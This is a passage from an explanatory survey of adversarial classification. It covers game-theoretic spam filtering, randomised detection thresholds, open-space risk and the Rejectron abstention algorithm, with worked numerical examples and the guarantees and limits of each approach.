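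The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for each false alarm, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The new filter missed 93 and had no false alarms. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 and the new filter missed 164.

These results depend on a simulated spammer whose behaviour matched the filter's assumptions exactly. If a real spammer were willing to add 25 words rather than 20, the filter would not account for altered spam that needed 21 to 25 extra words, so it would underestimate how much of the innocent-looking mail began as spam. Dalvi and colleagues recognise that neither side will know the other's costs exactly, and list this as future work.

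The filter also calculates only one move ahead. In one version of a simulation with repeated rounds, the spammer added words that the filter associated with legitimate email, and the filter learned to drop that association. The spammer then stopped using those words, so the association returned. The filter's performance kept switching between two levels.

### Looking for a stable outcome

A Nash equilibrium avoids such cycles. It is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, looked for filters that form part of such a pair. In the fuller version by Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, the two sides solve

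filter: minimise over w: Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(f(ẋᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ Ω(w)

senders: minimise over ẋ: Σᵢ c′ᵢ ℓ′(f(ẋᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ′ Ω′(x, ẋ)

Here f is the filter's score with weights w, and ẋᵢ is the altered version of training message xᵢ. Each side has its own loss (ℓ or ℓ′) and its own weight for each message. The last term in the first line is ordinary regularisation, and the last term in the second is the senders' penalty for altering their messages. The training program searches for weights and alterations that solve both problems at once.

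Whether this is useful depends on how many equilibria exist. If there are two and each side prepares for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues proved that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the two penalty terms are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a bounded, convex set. They also gave further conditions under which there is exactly one. The 2009 paper had stated such conditions, but Kanzow found a mistake in the proof, and the 2012 paper replaces that proof. Brückner and colleagues used this theory to derive equilibrium versions of logistic regression and the SVM, which they tested on email.

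The convexity condition fits real messages poorly, because it requires that senders can also use any point between two allowed ones, and no email lies halfway between one with two links and one with three. The theory also assumes that both sides move at the same time and that each knows what the other is trying to minimise. A spammer who probes a deployed filter before designing a message moves second and knows more. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, and its solution can differ from that of the simultaneous game.

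### Why a defender may randomise

Sometimes there is no equilibrium in which both sides follow a fixed rule. If a filter has a fixed threshold, the attacker stays just below it, and the defender then wants to lower it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, solved a game of this kind exactly. An attacker who chooses behaviour v receives

R(v) − c_d if the filter flags v, and R(v) otherwise

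so the attacker keeps the reward R(v) even when caught, but pays a detection cost c_d. The defender's payoff is the negative of this, minus a cost for false alarms.

In one of their examples, each user accesses a server up to 100 times. Ordinary users average 20 accesses, and one user in five is an attacker. An attacker gains 1 per access and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. A filter that flags everyone with at least 24 accesses would limit an undetected attacker to 23, but it would also flag about 19% of ordinary users.

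At equilibrium, the filter picks a new threshold at random each time. Each threshold from 24 to 100 has probability 1/120, which is the reward for one more access divided by the penalty for detection. The remaining 36% of the time, the filter flags nobody. An attacker who stops at 23 accesses is never caught and gains 23. One who makes 100 accesses is caught with probability 77/120, so the average gain is 100 − 77 = 23, and every number in between gives the same average. Randomising therefore holds the attacker to the same gain as the fixed threshold, but flags only about 0.45% of ordinary users instead of 19%.

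The attacker also randomises at equilibrium, choosing each number of accesses mostly in proportion to how often ordinary users make that many. For any number from 24 to 100, the odds that the user is an attacker are the same, 140 to 120. Within this range, the defender therefore can't use the count to separate attackers from busy ordinary users, which is a form of data nullification. It arises here because the attacker adapts to the defender's costs, even though the filter doesn't draw a tight boundary around ordinary behaviour.

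Even if the defender has misjudged the attacker's costs, the average loss per attacker stays at 23, provided that catching one is still worth 120 to the defender. If detection costs the attacker only 60, making 100 accesses brings an average gain of 61.5, so the attacker always does that. If detection costs 240, the attacker always stops at 23. But if the defender has also overestimated the value of catching an attacker, and it is really 60, the average loss against 100 accesses rises to 61.5. Dritsoula and colleagues proved in general that the equilibrium strategy gives the defender the best possible payoff against the worst the attacker can do. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues has no such guarantee.

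The defender can also misjudge what the attacker knows. In another experiment, the defender's payoff rose when it secretly added a second feature. The payoff fell once the attacker knew about the feature, and most of the gain was gone after both sides had adapted.

Dritsoula and colleagues point out that the model doesn't fit spam filters, because a spammer gets nothing from a blocked message. It fits fake accounts or malicious apps better, since these do some harm before anyone removes them. The model also doesn't show that defenders should always randomise. According to the Vorobeychik and Li work mentioned earlier, a defender facing free-search attackers may do better with a fixed classifier.

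### A penalty on accepting empty space

All these objectives measure the filter's performance on training data or altered versions of them. Scheirer and colleagues proposed an objective in 2013 that also covers the space in between. They were interested in open-set recognition, where new inputs may belong to none of the classes in the training data. Their open-space risk is

R(f) = (volume of open space that f accepts) / (total volume that f accepts)

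where open space means the region far from the known examples of the class. The program minimises this risk plus λ times the error on the training data. The second term is necessary because a filter could otherwise achieve a low risk by accepting almost nothing.

A linear filter accepts an infinite volume if the features have no limits, so both volumes need to be measured within a reference region. Scheirer and colleagues used a ball large enough to contain all the known examples of the class and the open space under consideration. The designer has to choose the ball's radius, but if the accepted region is bounded, the radius stops affecting the risk once the ball contains that whole region. For a linear filter, the risk approaches 1 as the ball grows. In a security application, the reference region should ideally contain only inputs that an attacker can build, since accepting an email that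 can't exist does no harm.

The cube can serve as the reference region for the filters in the earlier examples. Suppose everything more than 0.272 from the legitimate centre counts as open space, so 99.9% of legitimate inputs lie within that distance.

| Accept if | Share of cube accepted | Open-space risk |
|---|---|---|
| sum above 5 | 50% | 0.99999 |
| sum above 7 | 1.3% | 0.9996 |
| every feature between 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.0006% | about 0.5 |
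| within 0.272 of the centre | 0.0006% | 0 |

The second filter accepts far less space than the first, but its open-space risk is almost the same. With many features, nearly everything that a linear filter accepts is open space, so the ratio is little help in judging which linear filter is safer. The accepted volume, or its logarithm, would distinguish the filters better.

Scheirer and colleagues implemented this idea by adding a second, parallel boundary to a linear SVM. The filter accepts only inputs between the two boundaries, and the program moves both to reduce the combined risk. This stops an attacker who keeps adding the same innocent keyword, because the score eventually passes the second boundary. In the cube, however, accepting only sums between 7 and 8, instead of all sums above 7, removes only about 2% of the accepted space and doubles the false alarms. An attacker can also stay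 between the boundaries by raising some features and lowering others. A boundary that encloses the data on all sides would prevent this, but it would bring back the false alarms and lookalike attacks described earlier.

### Guarantees for a classifier that may abstain

A classifier that must label every input cannot guarantee good results on arbitrary inputs, because an attacker needs only one input that the classifier gets wrong and can then send that input repeatedly. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed that a guarantee becomes possible if the classifier may abstain and sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding when to do so.

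Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a rule h on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Among all rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever the two rules differ, and repeat step 2 with the remaining inputs.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h for everything that remains.

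Suppose that legitimate files have sizes within some unknown range and all others are malicious. The legitimate training files are between 40 and 60 kilobytes, and the closest malicious ones are 30 and 75. Training happens to produce a rule that accepts files from 31 to 74. An attacker discovers this and puts 12 files of 35 kilobytes into a batch of 100. With ε = 5%, Rejectron looks for another range that fits the training data and finds 40 to 60, which disagrees with the first rule on all 12. It abstains on files from 31 to just under 40 and from just above 60 to 74, so none of the attacks gets through.

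The proof relies on the true rule always fitting the training data. If h mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, so the algorithm couldn't stop. Legitimate users are fairly safe too, because Rejectron never abstains on a training example and new inputs from the same source mostly resemble the training data.

To state the guarantee, let n be the number of labelled examples and also of test inputs, and let d be the VC dimension of the family of rules. For any probability δ of failure, set

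ε = √( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier mislabels at most a share ε of the test inputs. If the attacker produced these by replacing part of an honest batch, the classifier also abstains on at most a share ε of that honest batch. The attacker may know everything about h and the algorithm, and may replace any number of inputs with anything. There is no fixed limit on how often the classifier abstains on the attacker's inputs, and a large attack may force it to abstain very often.

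This protection requires a lot of data. Ranges on a line have a VC dimension d of 2, and 100,000 labelled examples give an ε of 2.7%. A linear filter with the 57 features of Spambase needs about 30 million labelled emails, and as many unlabelled ones, for an ε of 1%. Part of this requirement is unavoidable. Ordinary learning, where new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that protection against arbitrary inputs can require a number proportional to d/ε², which is about 100 times as many for an ε of 1%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

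A low error rate can still allow many successful attacks. In the example with file sizes, an attacker who sent four files instead of 12 would have stayed below ε, and all four would have got through. If a filter handles a million inputs a day, an ε of 1% allows up to 10,000 successful attacks a day.

The guarantee also assumes that the true rule belongs to the chosen family. Suppose the family is linear rules in the cube, and an attacker sends the corner where every feature equals 1. The legitimate cluster lies between the malicious cluster and this corner, so a linear rule that rejects both also rejects the legitimate data. All linear rules that fit the data therefore accept the corner, so Rejectron never abstains there. Box-shaped rules would disagree about the corner, but they have a VC dimension of 20 instead of 11 and require about twice as many examples.

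If even the best rule in the family makes some mistakes, no algorithm can always keep both the error rate and the rate of unnecessary abstentions below √(η/8), where η is an upper limit on the best rule's error rate. For η = 1%, that threshold is about 3.5%. Data nullification has a similar harmful effect.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. Their simulated attacker found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 near copies of each image by slightly changing a single pixel. The defender trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images and abstained on those that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, the defender abstained on most of the copies but rarely on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides when to abstain without seeing the test set, failed on the copies.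 This attack was easy to detect, since a blacklist that catches near copies would also have stopped it.

Later work has dealt mainly with computing time and with inputs that arrive one by one. Step 2 of Rejectron can be very slow because it requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on an arbitrary set of labels. Kalai and Kanade showed in 2021 that an easier kind of learning, with errors in the labels of only one class, is enough. In 2024 Goel, Shetty and colleagues found fast algorithms for decision trees and some other families of rules when the training data follow a simple distribution such as a bell curve. For inputs that arrive one by one, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2023 that a learner can handle attacks mixed into the stream if it is given the distribution of the ordinary inputs and the correct label after each prediction.

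### Which objective fits which attacker

Most of the objectives above make evasion harder but don't help the defender recover afterwards. Sethi and colleagues consider recovery equally important.

| Objective | Minimal-change attacker | Free-search attacker | Recovery after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max or MMA training | Good fit if the measure of change is right | Little help, unless a one-sided attack moves the boundary | Not considered |
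| Games | Good fit if the costs are right | Possible if the model allows any behaviour | Attacks may copy ordinary behaviour |
| Open-space risk | Depends on where the boundary moves | Good fit | Successful attacks may be lookalikes |
| Abstention with a test batch | Covered if attacks are numerous | Covered if attacks are numerous | Helps to find suspicious groups |

A defender can use either a worst-case objective or a game against attackers for whom each change has a cost, such as card thieves and phishers. The game makes better use of what the defender knows about those costs, but the worst-case objective needs only an upper limit on what the attacker can change. Bots that imitate users have almost no such limit, so the defender has to shrink the region of inputs the classifier accepts or watch for unusual groups of inputs.

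Abstention comes closest to covering recovery. Rejectron abstains on the inputs that the training data leave undecided, so a person who labels a sample of them gives the filter the examples it lacks. Sethi and colleagues similarly monitor disagreement within an ensemble, but an attacker could evade this by choosing inputs on which the members agree. Rejectron is harder to evade in this way because it receives the attacks before it picks the rule that disagrees most. But it needs a full batch of inputs, so a filter that must decide immediately can use it only to review past decisions.
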